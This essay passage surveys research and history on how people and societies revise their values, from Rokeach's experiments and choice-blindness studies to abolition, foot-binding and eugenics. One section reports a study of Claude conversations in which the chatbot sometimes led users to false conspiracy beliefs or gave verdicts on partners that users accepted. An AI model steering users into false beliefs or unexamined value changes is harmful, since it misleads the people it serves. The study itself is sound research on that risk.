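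Later work has looked for assumptions weak enough to be safe but strong enough to be useful. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a program to learn both a simulated person's reward function and their planner. They assumed either that the planner was close to rational or that the program already knew the rewards in some tasks. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but using a planner that could be learned reduced accuracy more than learning it improved accuracy.

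We could also look inside the person's head, since two people who behave identically might do so by different processes, but we would still have to decide which process expresses the person's values and which produces mistakes. Petersen discusses a well-known example of a frog that snaps up a small metal ball. The frog made a mistake if it was after a fly, but it got what it wanted if it was after any small dark thing that moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that richer behaviour narrows down the possibilities. For example, a frog that moves to another pond after a diet of metal balls is more plausibly after flies. That seems right, but only if we assume that frogs are fairly good at getting what they want.

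## Studies of people examining their values

People, unlike frogs, can say what they were after. Their answers still have to be interpreted, but researchers can compare what people say and do before and after they examine their values. A control group helps show whether the examination caused the change. Researchers have judged these changes by very different standards.

### Freedom first, equality eleventh

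The American social psychologist Milton Rokeach began the best-known experiments of this kind in the late 1960s. He asked students at Michigan State University to rank 18 values, including freedom, equality, wisdom and a comfortable life, by their importance as guiding principles. The students also stated their position on civil rights demonstrations, after which the control group went home.

The experimental group saw a table of how earlier students had ranked the same values. On average, those students had put freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenters suggested in a comment that those students were much more interested in their own freedom than in other people's. A second table showed that supporters of the demonstrations had ranked equality much higher than opponents had, and the experimenters asked whether the opponents cared about their own freedom but were indifferent to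 everyone else's. The experimental group compared the tables with their own rankings and rated how satisfied they were with those rankings.

Rokeach reported the results in *Long-Range Experimental Modification of Values, Attitudes, and Behavior* (1971). He tested the students again after three weeks, three to five months, and 15 to 17 months. By the last test, the experimental group had moved equality up by about 2.7 places and freedom by about 1.6, compared with about 0.3 and 0.2 in the control group.

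The students might only have learned to give a more respectable answer, so Rokeach also looked at what they did. Some months after the session, they all received a letter from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, inviting them to join for a dollar. A second letter followed about a year later, and neither mentioned the experiment. About one in four of the experimental group responded, compared with about one in ten of the control group.

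Rokeach thought that people need to see themselves as moral and competent, and that the tables had made some students dissatisfied with themselves. Students who were unhappy with how they had ranked freedom or equality changed the most. By this standard, a change of values succeeds if it lasts and brings people's values into line with their picture of themselves, whether or not equality deserves a higher place.

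In 1979, Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube tried the method on television. All three main networks broadcast their half-hour programme, *The Great American Values Test*, at the same time in one part of Washington State, while a similar city nearby did not receive it. Weeks later, organisations promoting related causes sent appeals to people in both places. People who had watched the programme without interruption gave several times as much money as people who hadn't watched. This comparison is weaker than the one between the students, because viewers chose whether to watch. In a 1994 review of the method, Grube, Mayton and Ball-Rokeach concluded that it could produce lasting changes, with more consistent effects on values than on behaviour.

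### Who chose the direction?

A student can consistently rank freedom first and equality eleventh. She may want freedom for everyone and care less about equality because she takes it to mean equal incomes. The students got the idea that the gap between the two rankings was selfish from a comment the experimenter had written.

Even a student who accepted Rokeach's comment could have closed the gap by caring less about freedom. Rokeach could also have commented, for instance, that people who rank equality highly tend to resent other people's success. If the students had then ranked equality lower and kept it there for 17 months, he would have had equally good evidence of a lasting change in the opposite direction.

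Some students may have guessed what Rokeach wanted to hear. Many of the changes were probably still sincere, because such guessing doesn't easily explain why students answered a letter from the NAACP months later. But a hint could still have prompted sincere changes. In a 1972 experiment, Rokeach and McLellan found lasting changes even among students who received information only about other people's values, which suggests that the tables and comments caused much of the change.

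In a 1979 chapter, *Can Values Be Manipulated Arbitrarily?*, Rokeach and Grube argued that an experimenter can't change people's values however he likes, because people accept only changes that improve their view of themselves. But people differ in what they admire, so a student who had grown up admiring toughness might think better of himself for caring less about equality.

Other psychologists have lowered people's support for equality by giving them an essay that attacked it (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003). Support did not fall among those who had first considered arguments in its defence. Maio and Olson had proposed as an explanation in *Values as Truisms* (1998) that people hold such values firmly but have hardly ever had to defend them. In their experiments, merely asking people for their reasons changed how important they said the values were.

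Some people may therefore discover during an experiment that they have no reasons for a value. They could take this as grounds to doubt the value, or look for reasons to hold it. A person who stops valuing equality after reading one hostile essay has probably examined it no more carefully than a student who ranked it higher after reading one comment.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Rokeach's students knew how they had ranked their values. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg of Lund University in Sweden tested what people do when someone secretly changes their answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), they asked 160 volunteers to rate how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some rated general principles and others rated current issues. One of the statements was that governments should be forbidden to fight crime and terrorism by monitoring e-mail and internet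 traffic on a large scale.

Volunteers rated how much they agreed with statements in a survey on a clipboard. When they turned the first page, a slip with two of the statements stuck to the back of the board, exposing reversed versions next to the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to. The researchers then asked the volunteers to explain some of their answers.

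Volunteers failed to notice more than half of the reversals, and 69% of them accepted at least one. Many argued clearly for the position they had just rejected, and 53% did so without hedging on at least one statement. Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely give an explanation that isn't true, as these volunteers did when they explained answers they had not given.

Some participants may have seen the change and kept quiet out of politeness, or because they thought they had misread the statement the first time. Others may not have had much of an opinion. A person who sees merit in both sides of the surveillance debate can honestly argue for either, and may have improvised both answers. Hall and colleagues compared each answer only with the one before it, so they did not have to decide which was better. Their result shows that a person's fluent reasons for a value are weak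 evidence that those reasons led her to it, or even that she held it five minutes earlier. It doesn't show that people have no real values.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues then tested whether the false answers had lasting effects. They reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given about political issues. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while another also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, both groups had moved towards the false answers, and the group that had explained them had moved considerably further. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. Participants with better analytical skills noticed more of the alterations,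 but those who were more involved in politics did not.

The people in the second group did much of what advisers recommend for examining a value. They considered the view, put their reasons into words and came to hold it more firmly, but the view came from the researchers. The father who says he always wanted respect is in a similar position if the idea first came from someone else. He may believe it more firmly the more persuasively he explains it.

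Both experiments concerned opinions on particular questions, and people may know their deeper commitments better. A lifelong pacifist, for example, probably wouldn't defend conscription as something she had always supported.

### The order of the cases

If confabulation came mainly from inattention, people trained to examine moral questions might confabulate less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a different method to test such people's judgements in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave hypothetical cases to 324 professional philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside universities, and varied the order of the cases. One pair contrasted pushing a man into the path of a runaway vehicle with diverting the vehicle towards one man.

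The order in which people read the cases affected all three groups about equally. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death, for example, may find it harder to approve of diverting the vehicle, because both actions kill one man to save five. After judging the cases, the philosophers also said whether they accepted general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. Their answers depended substantially on which case they had read first.

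This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct particular judgements by consulting principles. If the order of the cases influenced both the judgements and the principles, they may fit together for that reason alone.

In a later paper, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that reflection and expertise didn't reduce the effect of the order in which cases were presented. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue were no less affected by the order.

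In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Horvath and Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, though the ethicists sometimes did slightly better than the laypeople.

The standard in these experiments is that the order of the cases shouldn't affect how people judge them. Hardly anyone disputes this, and researchers can apply it without deciding whether pushing the man is wrong. A defender of the philosophers could argue that one order brings out a real similarity between the cases, so people who read them in that order judge better. If so, people who read them in the other order may have missed the similarity, with no way of knowing that they had.

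The experiments don't show how much order matters outside them. A doctor who has thought about euthanasia for 30 years has met the relevant cases in many different orders, so the effects of order may partly cancel out, but she has met only the cases that came to her.

### A class on eating meat

A university class is closer to how people ordinarily reconsider their values. To test whether such a class changes what students do, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity (*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, 2020). The students read an article, could watch a related video and discussed the topic for 50 minutes in small groups.

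In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. In both groups, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat before the class. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the control group.

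The receipts matter because people often don't act on their opinions about meat. When Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors for a 2014 paper, 60% of ethicists said regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the ethicists were not detectably less likely to say they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

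In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. Half also saw a film with footage from factory farms. Before the class, 37% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and a few days later 54% did. The film made no difference to their opinions. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers obtained, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%, but it did not change among 226 students who had not taken the class. The effect on purchases may have been larger among students who saw the film, but the sample was too small to be sure.

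The first study randomly divided students taking the same courses, so the instruction almost certainly caused the difference, but it is unclear which part of the instruction did. The students may have found Rachels's argument convincing, or they may have gone along with their classmates or a teaching assistant. The follow-up makes upsetting footage a less likely explanation, since students who saw no footage changed their minds as often.

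Schwitzgebel and colleagues measured whether students' opinions and purchases changed, which did not require assuming that eating less meat is better. Readers will disagree about whether the students corrected a mistake. Those who accept Singer's argument for eating less meat will think so, while a cattle farmer will think the university persuaded the students of something false. As in Rokeach's experiments, the materials favored one conclusion.

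Researchers could test whether the students were responding to reasons by varying the quality of the argument. If a bad argument for vegetarianism reduced meat purchases as much as a good one, the students were probably responding to something else, such as the authority of the university. Researchers could also give some students the best available defence of eating meat. If their opinions moved just as far in the opposite direction, the class would be changing values without favouring the better-supported view. If students who read both sides reached the same opinion whichever they read first, we would have more reason to think that the arguments themselves had persuaded them.

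Other evidence suggests that changes like these can last. Economists led by Andrew Jalil gave students at an American college a 50-minute talk on meat, climate change and health. Over the next three years, the share of meals they bought that contained meat was 5.6 percentage points lower than in a control group that heard a different talk. But the talk on meat was mostly about facts, and a student who already cared about the climate could eat less meat without changing her values.

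### Stories about becoming wiser

In most of these studies, researchers recorded people changing their minds. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, instead asked people to judge whether moving from one value to another would be an improvement. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, to find out which values an AI system should follow.

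Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old son behave properly when he plays on his computer instead of doing his homework. A language model, GPT-4, then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant offered a slogan or a rule, the model asked what good the rule was meant to protect, or when the participant had lived by it. It used the answers to produce a "values card", which listed what the participant paid attention to when making such choices.

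GPT-4 also wrote stories in which an imaginary person moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another if, in a particular context, someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might clarify what had really mattered about the other, or balance it with other concerns. This follows Taylor's idea that a step can be a gain even if nobody knows the final standard.

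The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links. Each link represented a step from one value to another that most of the people who judged it considered a gain in wisdom. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which following the steps would lead a person back to their starting value. Participants also saw where their own value stood relative to two others, and 89% thought its position was fair.

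Klingefjord and colleagues also found some evidence that the method's results reflect relevant experience. In 60 interviews about abortion, the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one, and the value these women expressed most often was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the ranking when indirect votes were counted too, but fell slightly when only direct votes were counted. Counting indirect votes means that if B beats A and C beats B, for example, C gets some credit for the votes that B received. The evidence is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one topic, and people who have faced a choice may not have judged it well.

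The stories are a bigger problem. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom by identifying what both values were really about and then explaining what the person had come to understand. Participants could answer "no" or "not sure", so the votes aren't meaningless, but they were judging a story told from the viewpoint of someone who already held the later value. A stronger test would give half of the participants an equally careful story about the opposite change. If most people in each group accepted their story, the votes would mainly measure how well GPT-4 writes. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that nobody yet knows how much.

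The near-absence of cycles is less impressive than it sounds. The graph has 100 links among 85 values, so most pairs of values have no direct comparison, and there are few loops in which people could have contradicted themselves. Also, if GPT-4's stories tended to present the same values as wiser, readers who found the stories plausible would produce a graph with few cycles.

All three researchers later contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues more broadly that models of value should be able to represent one value as a "stepwise, demonstrable improvement" on another. According to the paper, a list of preferences can record that a society stopped accepting slavery, but it can't distinguish this from an arbitrary change of taste. The paper suggests that a new value could be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one,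 or resolves a conflict between two. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the people she talks to, which would explain when each should come first.

But a worse value could also resolve that conflict. A courtier might decide that what matters is pleasing the powerful, and he would then know exactly when to be honest and when to be tactful. Edelman and colleagues say such theories identify improvements from the perspective of the person or moral community concerned, and the courtier would be satisfied from his own perspective. They cite the moral graph as an early demonstration of their approach, which they describe as still mostly theoretical. They also list as an open question how to tell whether an AI system is helping someone think about their values or subtly manipulating them.

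### Telling learning from distortion

Researchers who study real conversations with chatbots have had to answer that question in practice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, during one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models classify the conversations, and the researchers read only summaries.

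The researchers asked how often conversations led people to make value judgements that were not authentically their own. They accepted that many changes are harmless, since people "naturally learn and refine their values over time through reflection and dialogue", so the classifier's instructions had to distinguish moral learning from distortion.

The classifier could count a case as distortion only if the user had adopted a value or moral position from the conversation and had later expressed regret or discomfort about it, or disowned it, because of the AI's influence. Without clear evidence, it had to answer "unknown". It had to count a change as learning if the user had thought about the AI's view and felt that the new position represented their own values, or if they had corrected a factual misunderstanding or put into words a value they already held. Signs of learning included pushing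 back during the conversation, feeling clarity or relief, and saying "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me".

Sharma and colleagues found no case of distorted values in the main sample. They warn that this doesn't show there were none, because they could see only one conversation at a time. A user might regret a change later without telling the chatbot, or might never notice it.

The researchers did find situations in which distortion could easily happen, such as people repeatedly asking whether they were in the wrong and accepting the chatbot's verdict on a partner or colleague. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases of this kind. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdicts and rarely disagreed with them.

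The criteria suit the purpose of the research, which was to study whether people keep control of their own values, but they don't separate better values from worse ones. A man who talks to a chatbot every night until he despises his sister shows several of the signs of learning if he feels relieved and says he has made up his own mind. If another man decides after such a conversation that he has treated his sister badly, but later resents the chatbot for making him feel guilty and says that this isn't who he is, the classifier may count his change as distortion. Huckleberry Finn would risk the same classification if a chatbot had persuaded him to help Jim, because he was sure that helping Jim was wrong.

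Sharma and colleagues used a different standard for beliefs about facts. The classifier looked for evidence that the conversation had led a user to believe something false, whether or not the user regretted it. The researchers found such cases in 0.048% of conversations. Some users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret.

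If the researchers had required regret in these cases too, they would have missed most of them. They could count contented believers because a claim, such as one about police surveillance, can be false whatever the believer thinks of it. They had no comparable standard for values, so they would not have counted anyone who was content with a worse value.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave higher ratings than average to conversations in which the chatbot might distort their beliefs, values or actions, and to those in which they had actually come to believe something false. Ratings were much lower where the classifier had identified distorted values, partly because the definition included only users who had expressed regret or discomfort.

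### Stability, consistency and self-approval

The changes in Rokeach's students and in the students who bought less meat lasted for months, so they were probably more than a passing mood or an attempt to please the experimenter. But an error can last as long as a correction, especially once someone has built an argument around it. Strandberg's participants still leaned towards the altered answers after a week, although the researchers had chosen which answers to alter without considering which view was right.

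Instability is more informative. If a philosopher finds that her view of a case depends on what she read first, and she agrees that the reading order is irrelevant, then something besides the merits of the case has influenced her. She has learned that her way of judging the case is unreliable, but not which of the views produced by the two orders she should keep.

Consistency has a similar limit, because a researcher who points out a contradiction can easily influence which judgement the person gives up. People can also quickly find coherent reasons for a position they never held, so someone who defends a position coherently may not have thought much about it.

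The figures on false beliefs are the best evidence about self-approval because they show that people can be satisfied with a change that researchers can independently identify as a mistake. Nobody has shown that satisfaction is a better guide to values, where researchers can't check for mistakes in the same way.

People's approval of their new view would count for more if they knew what had caused the change. Researchers could tell participants that someone had reversed their answers, or show Rokeach's students a comment that argued for freedom over equality, and then ask whether they still accepted the new view. Some would probably abandon it, which would suggest it had depended on the trick or the hint. Those who kept it would have ruled out one bad reason for holding it, though they would still be judging it by their own standards.

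## Historical cases of societies revising their values

Rokeach followed his students for at most 17 months, but historians can follow a society for generations. Sometimes the same people lived under one value and then another, and Dewey thought living by a value was the only real way to test it.

### Values as hypotheses

A baby who turns towards a voice already values something, in Dewey's sense, without judging it to be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that judgement begins when habit fails and people have to ask whether a thing is worth valuing. For Dewey, their answer contains a prediction that acting in a certain way will have certain consequences, and that they will value those consequences. They test the prediction by acting on it.

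When the father insisted on obedience at thirty, he predicted that he would be glad of the adults his children became. They became obedient adults, and he wasn't glad of it. Because he had predicted his own reaction, this counts against his old value on terms he accepted at the time. Dewey argued that demanding unquestioning obedience to moral rules keeps people immature, because they never find out whether they could live better.

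Someone who measures values by a fixed end, such as pleasure, tests how well each value serves that end but never tests the end itself. Dewey thought people can't sensibly settle on an end until they know what it will take to reach it and what will follow. Suppose a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a hungry-looking bear stands on the far side. She may decide she doesn't much want to reach the lake.

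A critic will say that she has only measured the lake against another end, her safety. Dewey accepted that deliberation always stops at something a person simply holds dear, but thought she could examine that too on another occasion. *Ethics reconstructed* contrasts him with Descartes, who wanted to check judgements against a plumb line of pure reason. It attributes to Dewey the view that no such universal plumb line has ever been available, and that people improve their tools by using them. According to *Dewey's moral philosophy* (Welchman, 2010), Dewey didn't believe in special moral facts but still thought that value judgements could be true or false in a pragmatic sense.

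Living by a value can change the person who judges the results, as becoming a vampire does in L. A. Paul's example. A recruit who expected to love his sect, and now does, has therefore confirmed his hypothesis. Dewey wanted people to consider the widest consequences for everyone, and described the good as what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire. That standard would rule out most sects, but only because he added sympathy to the test.

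### Abolition and the bias of power

Between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, European traders shipped about twelve million Africans across the Atlantic, and 10–15% of them died on the voyage, according to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and ended slavery in its Caribbean colonies in the 1830s. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who builds on Dewey, treats abolition as a case of societies improving their moral beliefs.

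As a contractualist, Anderson thinks the right principles are those that everyone could agree to live by. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that powerful people are badly placed to discover these principles, because they can force their rules on others and then assume that everyone finds the rules acceptable.

She finds this bias among abolitionists too. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, because anything less violated their rights. He agreed that slavery violated slaves' rights, but proposed freeing them over decades so that their owners wouldn't be ruined. William Wilberforce, who led the British campaign in Parliament, wrote in 1807 that the slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom, according to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*.

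Slaveholders had answers to the usual moral arguments. If an abolitionist cited the Golden Rule, a slaveholder could reply that in a slave's place he would want a kind master. Slaveholders also argued at length that slaves were happier than wage workers in the American North, whose employers dismissed them when trade was bad. Anderson's best evidence against this claim is that slaves kept escaping to the North, while northern workers did not go south in any numbers to seek enslavement. A few free black people in the South did petition for enslavement in the 1850s, but the historian Emily West has found that they mostly wanted to stay with their families when states threatened to expel them.

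Slaveholders themselves recorded escapes in newspaper advertisements for runaways, so this evidence doesn't depend on the winners' account. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he called drapetomania. He was explaining away escapes that defenders of slavery couldn't otherwise reconcile with their claim that slaves were content.

A slaveholder could have avoided the difficulty that runaways posed by dropping the claim that slaves were content. James Henry Hammond, a senator from South Carolina, argued in 1858 that every society needs a class of people to do its menial work, and runaways don't refute that argument. But most defenders of slavery did say that slaves were content. They had therefore accepted that slaves' contentment mattered, and on this point their view failed by their own standard.

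### Petitions, revolts and the experience of freedom

Anderson uses "contention" for the ways people complain about rules, demand changes and disrupt ordinary life until others have to respond. In 1792 British campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions against the slave trade, with nearly 400,000 signatures, and many families gave up sugar grown by slaves. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Mary Prince published accounts of their lives. Enslaved people broke tools, walked off plantations and sometimes rebelled. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of them joined a revolt that began after Christmas 1831, and Parliament passed the Emancipation Act less than two years later.

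Anderson sees these acts as evidence as well as pressure. If right principles are those that everyone could accept, each escape shows that someone didn't accept slavery. In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams similarly treats social movements as sources of moral inquiry that philosophers can learn from.

Emancipation then gave people something to compare with slavery. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes the new labour systems in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living, and examines what people thought they were testing. In Jamaica, many freed people left the estates to farm small plots, and sugar production roughly halved. Planters could call this a failure, and British abolitionists were often disappointed too, since many had hoped for a grateful peasantry that would keep cutting cane for low wages. But families who now grew their own food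 had good reason to call it a success. Anderson concludes that by taking part in the argument over what freedom meant, freed people gained more of it than many white abolitionists would have given them based on abstract principles.

The disagreement over sugar shows that people can interpret the same experiment in living differently. Anderson argues that everyone affected should help interpret these experiments, because they are then more likely to correct one another's biases.

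She compares this with a double-blind drug trial, in which neither doctors nor patients know who has received the drug. Blinding removes the influence of wishful thinking, which makes the result more trustworthy, though it may still be wrong. She told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that moral conclusions are likewise more reliable when people have counteracted the biases of power. She can therefore call abolition an improvement without comparing it with a complete list of moral truths.

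Medical researchers know that wishful thinking distorts their results because they can compare blinded trials with unblinded ones and see which patients recover. Anderson needs another way to show that power distorts moral judgement. She can point to Condorcet, who applied his own principle to women but not to slaves, and to slaveholders, who falsely claimed that slaves were content. Both made errors by their own standards. But Anderson also assumes that a rule needs the agreement of everyone who lives under it, which is itself a moral standard. A believer in natural hierarchy rejects that standard, and she can't use the experiment to prove it to him.

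### What historians of abolition add

Historians disagree about how novel the moral case against slavery was. The Sentience Institute's history of the British abolition movement quotes the economic historian Robert Fogel as saying that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years". According to the description of *Abolitionist Ideas*, a talk by the historian John Coffey, a visitor to Britain around 1700 would have heard people call slavery a moral evil, but nobody would have suggested that it could be abolished. If Coffey is right, people's moral judgement of slavery changed less over the next century than their belief about whether it could be abolished.

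The timing of Britain's campaign against the slave trade also complicates Anderson's account. Enslaved people had resisted since the trade began, so their resistance can't by itself explain why the campaign formed in the late 1780s. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Britain had just lost a war in which each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way to show moral seriousness.

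Material interests may have mattered too. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer worth much to the British economy. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament abolished it. If Drescher is right, Britain acted against its economic interest, which makes a moral motive more plausible.

A society can correct a value without persuading the people who held it most firmly. Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation when Britain abolished slavery, and the American South fought a war to keep it. Many owners never revised their values; other people outvoted or defeated them. But people with worse values also win votes and wars, so victory alone doesn't show that a society has corrected its values.

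### When honour changes its object

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in *The Honor Code* (2010) that several practices ended long after the moral arguments against them were well known. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea over an insult. The law and the Church forbade duelling, and writers had been calling it foolish for centuries. Within about a generation, duelling had almost disappeared from Britain. Appiah argues that gentlemen had fought duels partly to show that they were gentlemen. Once tradesmen began to fight duels and newspapers began to mock them, a duel brought a man ridicule instead of honour.

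Chinese writers condemned binding girls' feet long before the practice ended, and an emperor tried to ban it in the 1660s. By the 1890s, reformers were arguing that it disgraced China. Kang Youwei told the emperor in 1898 that foreigners mocked the Chinese for it more than for anything else. Families joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A later survey in a rural district south of Beijing found that almost all the women born before 1890 had bound feet, while none of the girls born after 1919 did.

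Appiah thinks that in both cases people kept caring about honour but attached it to different conduct. That makes the changes look less like corrections, because fear of ridicule has little to do with why breaking a child's foot was wrong. National pride can also push people towards worse conduct. In 1914 British women handed white feathers, a sign of cowardice, to men who had not enlisted.

The end of foot-binding involved something closer to a correction. Parents believed that a girl with natural feet would never find a husband, and many must have hated hurting their daughters. The marriage pledges made that belief false for families who joined, so they could act on the concern for their daughters that they had always had.

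Honour may also explain less about the end of foot-binding than Appiah supposed. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed elderly women across rural China for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). They argue that binding kept young girls seated at work such as spinning, and that it died out when factory yarn made their labour worthless. If so, many families gave up the practice without first revising a value.

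### Progress as solving problems

Philip Kitcher, a British philosopher who also follows Dewey, gives a general account of such changes. In *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021), he argues that people can make progress *from* a bad situation without making progress *towards* a goal. Doctors, for example, don't need an idea of perfect health to see that they treat infections better than their predecessors did. Kitcher thinks ethics began as a way for small groups to live together although their members often ignored one another's needs, and that it progresses when people solve such problems.

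This avoids a fixed end, but people have to decide what the problem is. Cartwright thought the problem was that slaves ran away, and he recommended treatments that included whipping. Congress had passed a stricter law for returning fugitives in 1850. If that law had stopped every escape, slaveholders would have said a problem had been solved. Jaeggi's critics make the same complaint about her use of crises.

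Dewey recognized part of this difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people work out what a problem is as they try to solve it. They begin with a feeling that something is wrong, describe it, try a solution, and may revise the description if the solution fails, as a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis when the treatment doesn't work. This process can correct a bad description that leads to failure, but it doesn't help when a solution works as intended and only its victims object.

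Kitcher answers by asking what people would agree to call a problem if the discussion included everyone affected, relied on the best information available, and required each person to look for an outcome the others could live with. The runaways would then have a say, and the participants would reject Cartwright's description. The procedure is reasonable but idealised, and Hammond would have asked why the discussion should include slaves.

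### Eugenics

The changes described so far are easy to see as corrections because most people now welcome them. Many reformers of the early twentieth century also supported eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. They included the socialist Sidney Webb, the economist John Maynard Keynes and a large part of the American progressive movement. They thought they were correcting an old mistake, saying that people had treated having children as a private matter and neglected what they owed to later generations. A careful eugenicist could even have given a plausible account of why opponents clung to the older view, as the reversal test requires.

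Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. Sweden sterilised a similar number under laws of 1934 and 1941, though not all of them against their will. In 1927 the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a state that could vaccinate people by force could also sterilise them by force.

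Could a supporter have noticed at the time that something was wrong? He could have checked the arithmetic. Many eugenicists believed that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene, which affects only people who inherit a copy from both parents. If the gene makes up a share q of all copies and people mate at random, a share q² of the population is affected. If no affected person has children, q falls after n generations to:

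q / (1 + nq)

Suppose a recessive condition affects one person in 100. If no affected person had children, it would take about 22 generations to reduce this to one in 1,000, and about 306 to reach one in 100,000. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917, but they didn't end the eugenics movement. R. A. Fisher, a statistician and eugenicist, pointed out that the first generation alone would reduce the proportion of affected people by about 17%, and others concluded that the state would have to find the carriers as well.

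A supporter of the policy could also have asked the people it affected. By Anderson's reasoning, their resistance would have been evidence, but officials had made it hard to hear. Many of the victims were in institutions, and doctors told Carrie Buck's sister Doris that her sterilisation was an operation for appendicitis. She learned the truth decades later. If supporters of a policy have to lie to the people it affects, those people probably wouldn't accept it.

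Mass resistance to a change in values doesn't settle whether the change is a mistake, and neither does the exclusion of the people it affects. Large crowds marched against compulsory vaccination in Victorian England, and few people now think that their resistance showed vaccination to be wrong. The London committee that launched the campaign against the slave trade in 1787 consisted of twelve white men, so it left out the people who were being enslaved. A feeling of unease isn't enough either. In a discussion on Daily Nous' *Moral Progress & Moral Philosophers*, the philosopher Evan Westra argues that people should resist a bad new norm because they have judged its content, and not just because they find it annoying.

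Some people did judge the new value itself. The MP Josiah Wedgwood fought the Mental Deficiency Bill of 1912 in the name of individual liberty, and G. K. Chesterton published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922. Both relied on a value to which the eugenicists had come to give less weight. Wedgwood would still have objected if heredity had worked as the eugenicists believed and the calculation had favoured them. A supporter in 1925 therefore had enough evidence to doubt the science and suspect the procedure, but he would have needed to give more weight to consent to see that the new value was itself a mistake.

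### Does reasoning cause moral progress?

Anderson and Appiah both doubt that argument did much on its own. Many philosophers and psychologists still hold that moral progress often happens because large numbers of people reason their way to better beliefs. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) conclude that nobody knows whether this is true.

Their main target is Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's *A Better Ape* (2022). Kumar and Campbell describe "consistency reasoning", in which people notice that they judge similar cases differently and give up the less defensible judgement. When people also learn relevant facts, for instance that women can do a job once reserved for men, this reasoning should make their morality more equal and more inclusive.

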